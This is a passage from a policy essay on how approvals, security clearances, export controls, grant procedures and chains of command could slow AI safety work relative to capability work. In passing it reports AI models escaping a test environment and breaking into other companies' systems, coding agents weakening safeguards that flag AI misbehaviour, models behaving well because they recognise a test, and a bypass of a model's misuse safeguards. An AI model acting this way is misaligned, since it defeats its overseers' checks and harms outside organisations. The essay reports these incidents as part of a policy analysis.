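A sudden, large jump in capability causes a different problem, because nearly all additional work may then have to go into safety for a while, as Cotton-Barratt suggests. Private companies can move people fairly quickly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI, measured in workweeks, rose 77 percent between January and September 2026. The company attributed the rise to new hires, staff transfers and the aftermath of its models' attack on Hugging Face. A project where each transfer needs a new background check or a revised budget could not respond as fast.

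Problems like those in computer security also have no single completion date, so T_S becomes a series of deadlines. Each repair may need approval, while the people trying to misuse the system need none, which resembles the case of the foreign rival.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2025) examines whether slowing technology in general makes the world safer. It criticises earlier analyses for assuming that a world without further progress is perfectly safe. If a dangerous technology already exists, halting progress leaves people exposed to it. Faster development can shorten the exposure by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. The paper concludes that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. In an earlier draft, written alone, Aschenbrenner called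 the exposed period a "time of perils" and warned that even a short stagnation could do lasting harm. He also acknowledged that catastrophe might be unavoidable if growth adds risk quickly while further research yields less and less.

By their reasoning, the size of a negative margin can matter as well as its sign. Suppose each unprotected year carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. A margin of −1 year then means a 10 percent risk, and uniform drag that stretches it to −1.5 years raises the risk to almost 15 percent. If all the danger instead comes at the moment someone first runs the system, the length of the gap matters much less and uniform drag does little harm.

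The argument is about the speed of technology as a whole and gives no reason to hurry the particular technology that creates the danger, so it is compatible with Bostrom's proposal. It does count against the view that general slowness is safe. Risky technology already exists, such as models that have broken out of a test environment and attacked other companies.

The numbers so far were calculated as if nobody responds to friction by doing less safety work. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a model, built with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, in which rival developers split their spending between safety, which lowers the chance of disaster, and performance, which keeps them competitive. When developers can choose this split, slow approvals for safety projects could do more than delay them. A manager who sees a safety budget produce little for months has a reason to move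 the money to performance.

### When AI does most of the research

A fixed delay takes up a larger share of a project's time as the work speeds up. If a project needs ten months of work and two months for approval, the approval takes 17 percent of the total time. If AI agents cut the work to one month and the approval still takes two, its share rises to 67 percent. The whole project then finishes only four times faster, although the work goes ten times faster.

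*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) notes that faster work on some scientific tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. OpenAI expects the same in its own laboratory, with researchers spending more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

In the earlier example, safety work needs eight approvals and training runs need three. If AI makes both kinds of work ten times faster, the capability work takes 0.4 years and the safety work 0.5. Without approvals, the margin would be −0.1 years, a shortfall of about five weeks. With them, the capability arrives after 1.4 years and the safety work finishes after 2.5, so the margin is −1.1 years, and almost all of that shortfall is due to the approvals.

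AI agents are clearly doing more research work, though research has not sped up tenfold. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents finish delegated research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. EconoTimes reports that the rate varies by type of work, from 79 percent for watching training runs for problems to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. According to The Rundown AI, the agents now average 5.7 eight-hour days of running time per researcher per day.

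METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Ben Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the figure falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, METR was examining a private company that approves its own experiments, and requiring government approval for each experiment would create an obvious bottleneck.

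The restriction to well-defined tasks affects the margin because agents do well on tasks that end in a score a computer can calculate. Much capability work is like this, but alignment research often begins with disagreement about what to measure. If AI made capability work twice as fast and safety work only one and a half times as fast, capability work would take 2 years instead of 4 and safety work 3.3 instead of 5. The margin would fall from −1 to −1.3 years even without bureaucracy. Friction that mainly slowed capability work could then offset some of that loss, which is the best argument for welcoming it.

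AI also removes some kinds of waiting. Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. As informal delays like these disappear, formal ones make up more of the waiting that remains, because an agent cannot issue a permit on behalf of a government office.

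Adding more agents does not always speed up research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, labour or the means to divide it up, coordinate it and combine the results. Teams of agents that work together on one problem are one such means, and they may let researchers run in parallel some projects that a small human team would have done in sequence. A safety group could then submit eight applications together instead of one after another.

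That leaves the human decisions, and the published figures don't show whether safety work or capability work needs more of them. In September, OpenAI reported that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. People also still set research priorities and decide whether to enlarge, pause or release a system. Capability work therefore has only a few very important sign-offs, mostly around large training runs and releases.

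Safety work probably needs more human decisions per month of research than capability work does. When a model behaves well in a test, someone has to judge whether it would also behave well elsewhere or did so only because it recognised the test. Researchers cannot simply leave that judgment to the same model or a closely related one. In October OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI, which is a good reason to have a person approve any change to such safeguards. Even in mathematics, where a computer can check many of the proofs, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others the day after it released them.

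The hour an expert spends reading the evidence is part of the safety work, but the weeks a request waits before the expert opens it are friction. Anthropic has described Claude finding a fault in a data pipeline, repairing it, testing the repair and then asking an engineer whether to put it into use. A colleague can answer in minutes, while an outside agency might not answer until its next scheduled meeting.

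When AI research is fast, the rules for these requests could determine whether safety or capability work finishes first. In the accelerated example, safety work needed eight separate approvals and finished more than a year after the capability arrived. If officials approved all eight projects together, the safety work would take nine months, including a single three-month wait, and finish about eight months before the capability arrived.

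## Security clearances and nationality rules

A security clearance is permission to see classified information, which the government grants after a background investigation. If a government took over frontier AI and classified the models, almost everyone working on them would need one. Waiting for a clearance is a fixed delay, like the approvals in the earlier examples, but it applies once per new person instead of once per experiment. US rules also exclude most foreign nationals altogether.

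### From application to access

People cannot apply for a clearance on their own. An employer has to put them forward for a job that requires access to classified information, and a private employer needs a clearance too. Under the federal regulation *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (eCFR), a company cannot apply for itself either, and must be sponsored by a government agency or a contractor that already has clearance.

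The candidate gives fingerprints and fills in a long questionnaire on topics such as foreign contacts and past addresses. Investigators, mostly from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), check the answers against records and talk to people who know the candidate. Other officials, called adjudicators, then decide whether the candidate is eligible. An eligible candidate still has to be admitted to a particular programme, and then sees only the information the task requires.

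ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, published DCSA's latest averages for contractors' staff in 2026.

| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the case | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Decision | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

More than half of the time goes on the decision, after the investigators have finished.

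Government-wide figures look better. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), the highest-risk cases, which include Top Secret, took 148 days from start to finish between January and March 2026, down from 205 in the previous quarter but still about twice the target of 75. The 148-day figure excludes the slowest tenth of cases, which the contractor averages include. GAO found in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) that 86 percent of the older timeliness figures it analysed were inaccurate, and that much of what agencies reported from 2020 to 2024 understated the wait.

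AI may shorten clearance times further. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quotes a DCSA official who describes using AI for very small decisions and then passing the results to a person. Whole cases still take months on average, so any time saved so far has been in only parts of the process. Meanwhile, the agency's number of unfinished investigations has been growing since January. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September. CISA's work is defensive, and it was trying to rebuild after staff cuts the year before.

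If everyone on both sides waits eight months at the start, the safety margin doesn't change, because the wait delays the capability and the safety work equally. In the earlier example, the capability then arrives after about 4.7 years and the safety work finishes after about 5.7, so the margin stays at −1 year. The margin changes if one side can work during the wait or has more newcomers.

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates, from incomplete returns, that about 80 percent of new government staff start work after only a preliminary decision, which rests on a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick checks. For high-risk posts, this took 24 days in spring 2026. But starting work does not by itself give staff access to classified information. During the months of waiting for clearance, a new engineer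 could work on buildings, networks or ordinary software, while someone hired to test a classified model would have much less to do.

Newcomers probably make up a larger share of safety staff than of capability staff. OpenAI's safety work grew in 2026 partly through hiring, and a clearance rule would have delayed each outside hire. A manager could avoid the wait by choosing people who already have clearance, since moving them between employers within the Pentagon's system takes about two days. Cleared people are easier to find among network engineers and military software developers than among alignment researchers, many of whom come from universities and non-profit groups.

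### The rule on citizenship

Foreign nationals cannot hold a US clearance. ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* traces the rule to Executive Order 12968, which reserves eligibility for citizens. The main exception is a limited access authorisation, for someone with a rare skill that the government urgently needs. The government generally has to show that nobody with a clearance is available.

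DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* lists the steps for authorising a foreigner to see classified information. The employer first obtains either a written decision that the information may be released to a foreigner or an export licence from the State Department. The official responsible for the contract endorses the request, and the employer submits a plan for controlling the technology. The person then gets the kind of investigation required for a Top Secret clearance, but can be authorised only up to Secret.

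The exception also covers only one project and ends when the project does. Seeing classified information outside the approved scope counts as a security breach, which makes it harder to do research in which early results determine what to study next. A foreign interpretability researcher who found signs of deception in one classified model might need a second authorisation before looking for them in another. Alignment research has many promising students, but the exception better suits a famous expert with a settled task.

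If the information came from another government, that government must also consent in writing. For example, an American project that drew on classified British test results would need the British government's written consent before a foreign researcher could join.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The closest real test of such a rule came in June 2026, from export control law. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

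In a letter, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, relaying The New York Times, reports that executives had less than 90 minutes to act. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

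The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Letting a foreign colleague in a San Francisco office use a controlled model can count as an export, even though the model never leaves the country.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for the rest of its Glasswing partners, including the foreign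 ones.

The company and the administration agree that the government issued the order because it learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They disagree about how serious the problem was. The administration feared that hostile users could bypass the safeguards, and *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post, mentions concern about military intelligence users in China and Russia. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, quotes a senior official saying the company's handling of the problem had damaged the government's trust. Bove, citing Politico, adds that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

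Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and complained that the letter gave no details. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the bypass led the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them completed it. If that is right, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 protected very little, since they could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but anyone with access to the other models and the Amazon report could repeat the test.

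The order was a deliberate security measure rather than bureaucratic friction, but its nationality rule sorted people much as a clearance requirement would, by citizenship and without regard to their work. It was cruder in some ways, because an American with no background check could in principle have kept access while a British government tester could not, whatever checks they had passed. It also took effect in an evening, whereas a clearance requirement would have kept many American staff waiting for months.

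### Which work stopped

Work on the safeguards sped up during the shutdown. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the reported bypass in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Researchers from CAISSI (then called CAISI), the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, tried the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong. An American government body could therefore test the model while the order barred foreign ones from doing so.

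Much less is known about how the order affected research inside the company. It cut foreign employees off from both models, but neither Anthropic's two statements nor the New York Times reporting relayed by NDTV identifies a research team that had to stop. The employees quoted by the Times asked what to tell customers and whether the government wanted the company to exist. These accounts don't explain whether American researchers kept access while customers lost it. They also give no evidence on whether the order affected interpretability and alignment teams more or less than the teams building the next model.

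The effect on researchers probably depended on how they used the model. Those who used Fable 5 to write code could switch to an older model, much as OpenAI's researchers did after the August restrictions on Astra, but a researcher studying Fable 5's own behavior had no substitute. Safety research includes a good deal of such study, though engineers improving Fable 5 would have been stuck too. The order named only two finished models and didn't forbid training another.

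The evidence is clearer for people outside the company. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered cyber defenders from international partners. More than 150 security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the ban. Anthropic was also setting up a programme for outside researchers to report ways round Fable 5's safeguards, but they could not look for any until the model was available again.

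The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models and funds safety research, tried to break Fable 5's safeguards alongside US officials and private groups in the weeks before its launch. The order's wording would have excluded the institute's British staff afterwards. Anthropic did not say in its statements whether the institute had a test under way on 12 June, so the shutdown may have interrupted its work or only prevented follow-up.

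A permanent rule would probably have different effects, because companies would have time to check nationality and could cut off only foreigners. Greenberg Traurig advised its clients to start working out which of their staff could reach the models. American customers would then lose nothing, but foreign employees and testers would lose access for years instead of weeks.

### Would capability work lose more foreign specialists?

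Some people thought a nationality rule would mainly slow AI development. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, wrote that if the same restrictions applied to every company, developing frontier models would become unprofitable and perhaps illegal, because so many foreigners work on them at all the major laboratories. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that Dean Ball, a policy expert who served briefly in the Trump administration, speculated that people who fear extinction from AI, perhaps including some of Anthropic's staff, might welcome the order because it could slow development.

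Albergotti reports that many Anthropic employees are foreign nationals, but neither article gives a percentage for any company or safety team. Comparing the effects on safety and capability work would require the share of foreign nationals on each kind of team, not just across the company, and some idea of how easily citizens could take over their tasks.

Team size can matter as much as nationality. Suppose half of all staff are foreign nationals, spread at random across teams. A small safety team has one person who understands biological weapons, and a capability group has five people who can each repair a failed training run. A rule excluding foreign nationals would have a 50 percent chance of removing the safety team's only specialist, but about a 3 percent chance of removing all five engineers.

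Suppose instead that the capability group is 70 percent foreign and the safety team only 30 percent, as in the argument about foreign specialists. The safety team still has a 30 percent chance of losing its one expert, while the capability group has a 17 percent chance of losing all five of its experts. But the capability group also loses most of its people, and the few who remain have to do all the work. A rule like this could therefore slow capability work more overall while stopping particular safety tasks completely. Which effect is worse depends on whether the dangerous capability made those tasks necessary.

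A large slowdown in capability work is less likely because the remaining engineers could give some of their missing colleagues' tasks to AI agents. Agents are less able to take over the judgments that safety work needs.

Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry whom Kahn quotes, expected the order to persuade many Chinese-born researchers at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to return to China. If they joined a foreign rival, it would catch up sooner, and faster capability work abroad, under whatever safety rules applied there, would offset some of the slowdown in the United States. The controls lasted less than three weeks, too short to tell whether many people would have left.

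Safety researchers who moved abroad could keep working on theory and on public models, but they would lose access to the newest American models and contact with colleagues who could tell them how those models behaved.

### Testers outside the company

Safety work depends on outsiders more than capability work does. A company can train a model with only its own staff, but a test by people it doesn't pay is more credible and may catch things its staff missed. Many of these testers work for universities, small non-profit groups or foreign governments, and clearance rules create difficulties for all of them.

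To qualify for access to classified information under the federal regulation, an organisation must exist under US law, be located in the United States, and not be under so much foreign ownership, control or influence that access would harm the national interest. It also needs a senior manager, a security officer and an official responsible for insider threats, all with clearances, and the last two must be US citizens. A large AI company could easily fill these roles, but they could occupy a good part of the staff at a non-profit with six researchers before any model testing began.

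An agency can request a limited form of access for a single, narrowly defined contract, which would suit a small testing group. The agency has to describe a compelling need and formally accept the risk. The group still has to meet the other requirements, so this doesn't help a foreign institute.

Even an eligible tester might get clearance only after the next version of a model is out. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Someone who applied for a Top Secret clearance on the day Mythos 5 came out and waited the average time would get a decision in early February 2027. Testers who already had clearance would avoid this wait, so it would do less harm to a stable group of testers than to a new one. UK AISI's special hiring powers, described in a later section, do not affect American access rules.

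Foreign institutes can lose access to models without any formal rule. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic did not give UK AISI the model for pre-release testing, although similar American organisations received it. The US controls had ended two months earlier. It is unclear whether Anthropic was responding to American pressure, protecting itself against another order or acting for an unrelated reason, and it did not answer ITPro's request for comment. Some observers saw growing protectionism among American developers.

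OpenAI's behaviour does not fit that explanation well. UK AISI tested the company's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only after months of talks. By then Mythos 5 was no longer the newest version, and ENISA still had no access to Mythos 5.1.

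Foreign testers can lose time negotiating with a company as well as waiting for a government. A University of Surrey paper written in response to the June order recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such an agreement could protect UK AISI from a sudden American ban. It would not by itself oblige a private company to hand over a model before release, but if the US government owned the model, the two governments could arrange access directly.

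## Contracts, computing and grants

Researchers with clearances still need money and computing, which governments supply mainly through contracts for goods or services and grants for research. Much of the administrative work hardly depends on the size of the award. Applicants have to write proposals, lawyers have to agree who will own the results, and officials have to compare the bids and check the winner's accounts. A few enormous contracts can supply most of the computing for a large training run, whereas governments tend to fund outside safety research through dozens of small grants. The same procedures therefore use up a larger share of the safety money.

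### One procedure, two sizes of award

Suppose a $500,000 interpretability grant and a $5 billion computing contract each take six months to arrange and cost the recipient $100,000 in legal and administrative work.

| | Interpretability grant | Computing contract |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $500,000 | $5 billion |
| Legal and administrative cost | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost as a share of the award | 20 percent | 0.002 percent |
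| Length of the work | 1 year | 5 years |
| Extra time from a six-month wait | 50 percent | 10 percent |

Paperwork costing $100,000 would take a fifth of an interpretability team's $500,000 grant, but only 0.002 percent of a $5 billion computing contract. A contract that large needs many more lawyers, but even if the legal work cost a hundred times as much, it would take only 0.2 percent of the money. If the government spent the same $5 billion on $500,000 grants, it would have to sign 10,000 of them, and the recipients would spend $1 billion on paperwork.

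The wait is six months in both cases, so a single award on each side leaves the safety margin unchanged. But when a grant runs out, researchers may have to wait again for the next one. In the earlier example, safety work takes five years and capability work four. If the safety researchers rely on five one-year grants and wait six months for each, they finish after seven and a half years. The capability, delayed by one contract, arrives after four and a half, so the margin falls from −1 year to −3. Researchers who apply for the next grant while still working on the current one can avoid all but the first wait, but applications still take time from their research. A large company can also start work with its own money before a contract is signed, while a small non-profit may have to lay off staff as it waits.

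Large contracts can take much longer than six months. In 2018 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported on 129 Pentagon contracts for weapon systems, which took from less than a month to more than four years to go from solicitation (the formal invitation to bid) to award. One slow computing contract could therefore delay capability work more than several quick grants delay safety work.

Researchers also lose working hours after they win a grant. In a 2018 survey by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of US universities and federal agencies, lead researchers estimated that proposals, reports and other administration took up about 44 percent of the time they had for federally funded research. The survey covered all the sciences, including work with patients and laboratory animals that needs extra approvals, so AI researchers may lose less time.

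### The programme in the US AI Action Plan

The Trump administration issued its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, according to the *2025 AI Action Plan* entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The plan promised a research programme on interpretability, control (keeping AI systems within limits that people set) and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attempts to make a system fail). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead it with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF).

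The programme started under the name AI Forge. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for applicants, describes a workshop in January 2026 where eight frontier AI companies and the AI chiefs of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies agreed on research problems. According to NSF, the organisers published 15 of these problems in June and asked universities to say by the 22nd what they could contribute. Applications for funding were still not open, eleven months after the promise.

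GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page by the company that runs the programme's website, describes the steps that follow. A university submits a five-page abstract, several forms, the researchers' CVs and a signed letter of endorsement. Riverside Research, a non-profit that administers the programme, passes the abstracts to a governing council. The council chooses some teams to present at a Pitch Day, then picks the winners, and Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winner's university. The research lasts 12 months.

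In late August 2026 the page listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. By late November, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the organisers had set new problems for a second cycle, including how to control AI systems that do research on their own. DARPA does not appear to have announced any award from the first cycle. Even if work began in December 2026, one-year projects would finish 29 months after the administration promised them.

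Frontier models improved a great deal in that time. Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 within about three months of DARPA's request to universities, and OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on shorter research tasks between March and October.

Not all of the delay was friction, since talking to the companies first may have produced better research problems. The organisers also tried to keep some of the procedure simple. Universities don't need an existing federal contract to join, and the abstract is short. But other rules limit how much research the programme can start. Each university may submit only one abstract per cycle, on one problem, so a university with ten good AI laboratories has to choose among them first. A rejected team waits about six months for the next call.

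The first cycle also capped each project at $1.5 million, although DARPA had told universities to expect awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more. A lower cap makes the fixed costs larger relative to the award. Foreign participants add to those costs because each one, even a permanent resident, needs a separate justification and an identity check before the team can pitch. Only citizens and permanent residents may lead a project.

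Some of the money may not go to safety work. DARPA's guide includes, under interpretability, a problem about advancing AI systems that plan and carry out scientific research, and evaluating their results. Such evaluation is useful for safety, but building better automated scientists increases AI capability.

In July 2026 the US Energy Department chose nearly 300 projects for the Genesis Mission, its programme for using AI in scientific discovery (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). These projects do not train frontier models, and selection comes before the award is signed. Still, the comparison suggests that AI Forge's pace reflected its priority and design more than any fixed limit on how fast officials can read proposals.

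### Britain's Alignment Project

UK AISI opened its Alignment Project a week after the American plan came out, and the project moved much faster. It had £15 million from governments, companies and charities, a large sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder, had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said at the launch that alignment research was advancing too slowly to keep up with AI development.

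UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave a tight timetable. Applications opened on 30 July 2025 and closed on 10 September. Staff would sort the initial proposals in one week, shortlisted researchers would have four weeks to write full proposals with help from an expert, and everyone would have an answer by 19 November.

The public announcement came on 20 February 2026, three months after that date and almost seven months after the launch, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Some winners may have heard privately before then. Demand probably caused much of the delay. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101 and funded 60. New partners had raised the total to £27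 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The average grant was therefore about £450,000.

The two-stage process saved researchers a great deal of work. If an initial proposal takes two working days and a full one takes another ten, the applicants spent about 2,600 days in total, or 43 days for every grant awarded. They would have spent 9,600 days if all 800 had written full proposals. Large computing contracts also have losing bidders, but only a handful of companies can supply that much computing.

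According to its guidance, the institute pays grants monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A university can cover salaries until the money arrives, but a new non-profit might have to borrow.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), an early product of the grants, studies a training stage that tries to improve a model's behaviour before the final round of tuning. It came out in September, seven months after the awards and nearly 14 months after the launch. The paper cites work on the same technique that OpenAI published in March and Anthropic in May, so the researchers could follow up ideas that appeared after the funding decision. A contract with a rigid list of deliverables might have prevented that. The researchers also used AI to help design and run their experiments, which is one way that faster AI progress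 shortens safety work.

Seven months from launch to award is quick for a public research fund, but the models that worried the funders had advanced by more than one generation in that time. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the month of the awards, could rebuild a 16,000-line bioinformatics program without help. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, cites an estimate that this would take a human engineer between two and 17 weeks. By the time the September paper came out, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems.

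UK AISI had promised another round for summer 2026, but it never opened. The institute later told applicants in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. More than 700 applications had failed in the first round. Teams that had planned to improve their proposals and reapply lost at least several months, which probably did more harm than the first round's three-month delay.

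### Safeguarded AI's change of plan

ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, set out its Safeguarded AI programme in early 2024 and gave it £59 million. The plan was to let powerful AI act in places such as power grids only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks each proposed action against a mathematical model and requires a proof that the action is safe enough. One group of researchers would write the mathematical tools, and another would train specialised AI to use them.

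Training of the specialised models was to run from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027, according to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*. ARIA had set aside £18 million for it, nearly a third of the programme's budget. By late 2025, ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that the specialised ones no longer seemed worth building. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who directed the programme, says that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. METR's measurements showed the same trend.

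When applications were about to close, Dalrymple told two colleagues that ARIA would probably choose no winner. One of them asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" They did so after a call with the chief executive, and ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools.

Little of this was bureaucratic friction. Three or four people stopped a major competition within a few conversations, which few public funders could do. But the plan allowed about two years between the original thesis and the start of the training work, and frontier companies made that work unnecessary in less time. If ARIA had signed an ordinary two-year contract a few months earlier, it might have kept paying for something that companies were already selling. The applicants still lost the time they spent on their proposals.

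The programme's founders had also hoped that developers might keep high-risk AI off the open market, which would have given the programme time to demonstrate a safer way to use it, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that events proved this wrong. ARIA cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems such as supply chains and let the existing ones finish. It redirected the work to cybersecurity, with a call for proposals that closed on 1 July 2026. One of the existing teams had already interviewed more than 80 people in the drug supply business and built mathematical models of it.

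The programme needed AI that could write formal proofs, and the companies built it without ARIA's money. Dalrymple expects the tools to become more useful as models get better at proofs. A delay to frontier models would therefore have slowed this part of safety research too. The rest of the programme went less well. By May 2026, Ammann, who had taken over as director, thought countries had become less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to powerful AI instead.

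### Power, land and chips

So far the comparison has favoured capability work, because fixed costs are a smaller share of a large contract. But capability work also needs infrastructure that most safety research does not. A new data centre for frontier training can use as much electricity as a city, and its builder needs chips, land, permits, a grid connection and often a new power plant. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that US power projects completed in 2023 had typically taken about five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation, much longer than any grant in this section took.

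If permits added two years to capability work and grant procedures added six months to safety work, the capability in the earlier example would arrive in year 6. The safety work would finish in year 5.5, half a year before the capability instead of a year after it. This is the most plausible way for ordinary friction to help safety, because the permit delay comes from a physical need that the two kinds of work do not share.

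The benefit of slow permits depends on whether the next dangerous capability needs a new data centre. Companies already have very large ones, and they can keep improving their methods on the chips they own. Slow permits would matter more for a capability several years away than for one expected in 2027. Governments also have a strong reason to remove this delay, and sometimes do so through waivers for large projects. The American plan that promised AI Forge also called for more AI infrastructure and chip manufacturing.

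A shortage of electricity could still hurt safety researchers inside a state project. If fewer chips can run, a manager has to choose between a training run and a queue of interpretability experiments, and the experiments are easier to postpone.

### How much safety research needs frontier-scale computing?

Neither AI Forge nor the Alignment Project reports what share of its projects need computing on the scale of a frontier laboratory, but the size of the grants suggests that the share is small. An average Alignment Project grant, spent entirely on chips at an assumed $3 an hour, would buy about 200,000 chip-hours. A training run on 50,000 chips for two months uses 72 million. Grant holders can also get cloud computing from Amazon, but nothing in the programme's budget approaches the scale of a frontier training run.

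The 60 British projects include work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science. UK AISI chose three as examples. In one, economists from Yale and MIT study rules and incentives for AI systems, and most of that work should need very little computing. In another, a Stanford team is developing a more predictable way to train models and needs to test it at a meaningful scale. In the third, which probably needs the most computing, the non-profit LawZero is building an AI system in which one part proposes explanations and another checks them.

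Many projects need a frontier model to study but don't need a frontier-sized data centre. AI Forge tries to meet this need by giving university teams frontier models and cloud computing. Applicants estimate what they will use, and the cost does not count towards their main budget. There is no fixed ceiling, so each team has to justify its own figure.

These researchers depend more on permission to use the model than on electricity. If data centres were delayed, most of them could still work on existing models, but a slow decision about access would stop them even if many chips were idle. They may also need more computing as AI agents take over more of the experiments. A team of five people that runs hundreds of agents needs far more chips than the same team did in 2024, and under state control it would have to ask an official for them.

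## Chains of command and secrecy in government testing

Government testers who find something alarming in a model need to reach someone who can act on it. But several levels of officials may have to pass the finding up before anyone acts, and secrecy rules may keep it from people who could use it or notice a mistake in it.

Suppose a tester finds that a new model can help a novice break into a water company's network. The warning goes from the tester to the head of the testing office, then to the head of the parent agency, a cabinet secretary, and the White House. If the test takes ten days and the warning then spends five days with each of the four recipients, 30 days have passed, and a developer that planned to release the model after a month has released it. Officials may also drop the warning. If each of the four has a 90 percent chance of treating it as urgent, the chance that all of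 them do is only about two in three.

Requests to build something also go through chains of approval, but the applicants know they are waiting for an answer. A company whose permit is late will call to ask about it. Often nobody outside the government knows that a warning exists, so nobody follows up on it.

Secrecy does a different kind of damage by keeping findings from people who could act on them or correct them. Suppose five companies' models share a fault, and a tester who finds it in one model may report it only to the company that supplied that model. That company repairs the fault, but the other four leave it in place until their own staff or a criminal finds it. The finding may also be wrong, perhaps because the model saw the test questions during training, and outside specialists can't catch the error without access to the test. Compartmentation, which limits each person to the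 secret information their task requires, works when officials can tell in advance who will need a fact, but in safety research they often can't.

### CAISSI's year

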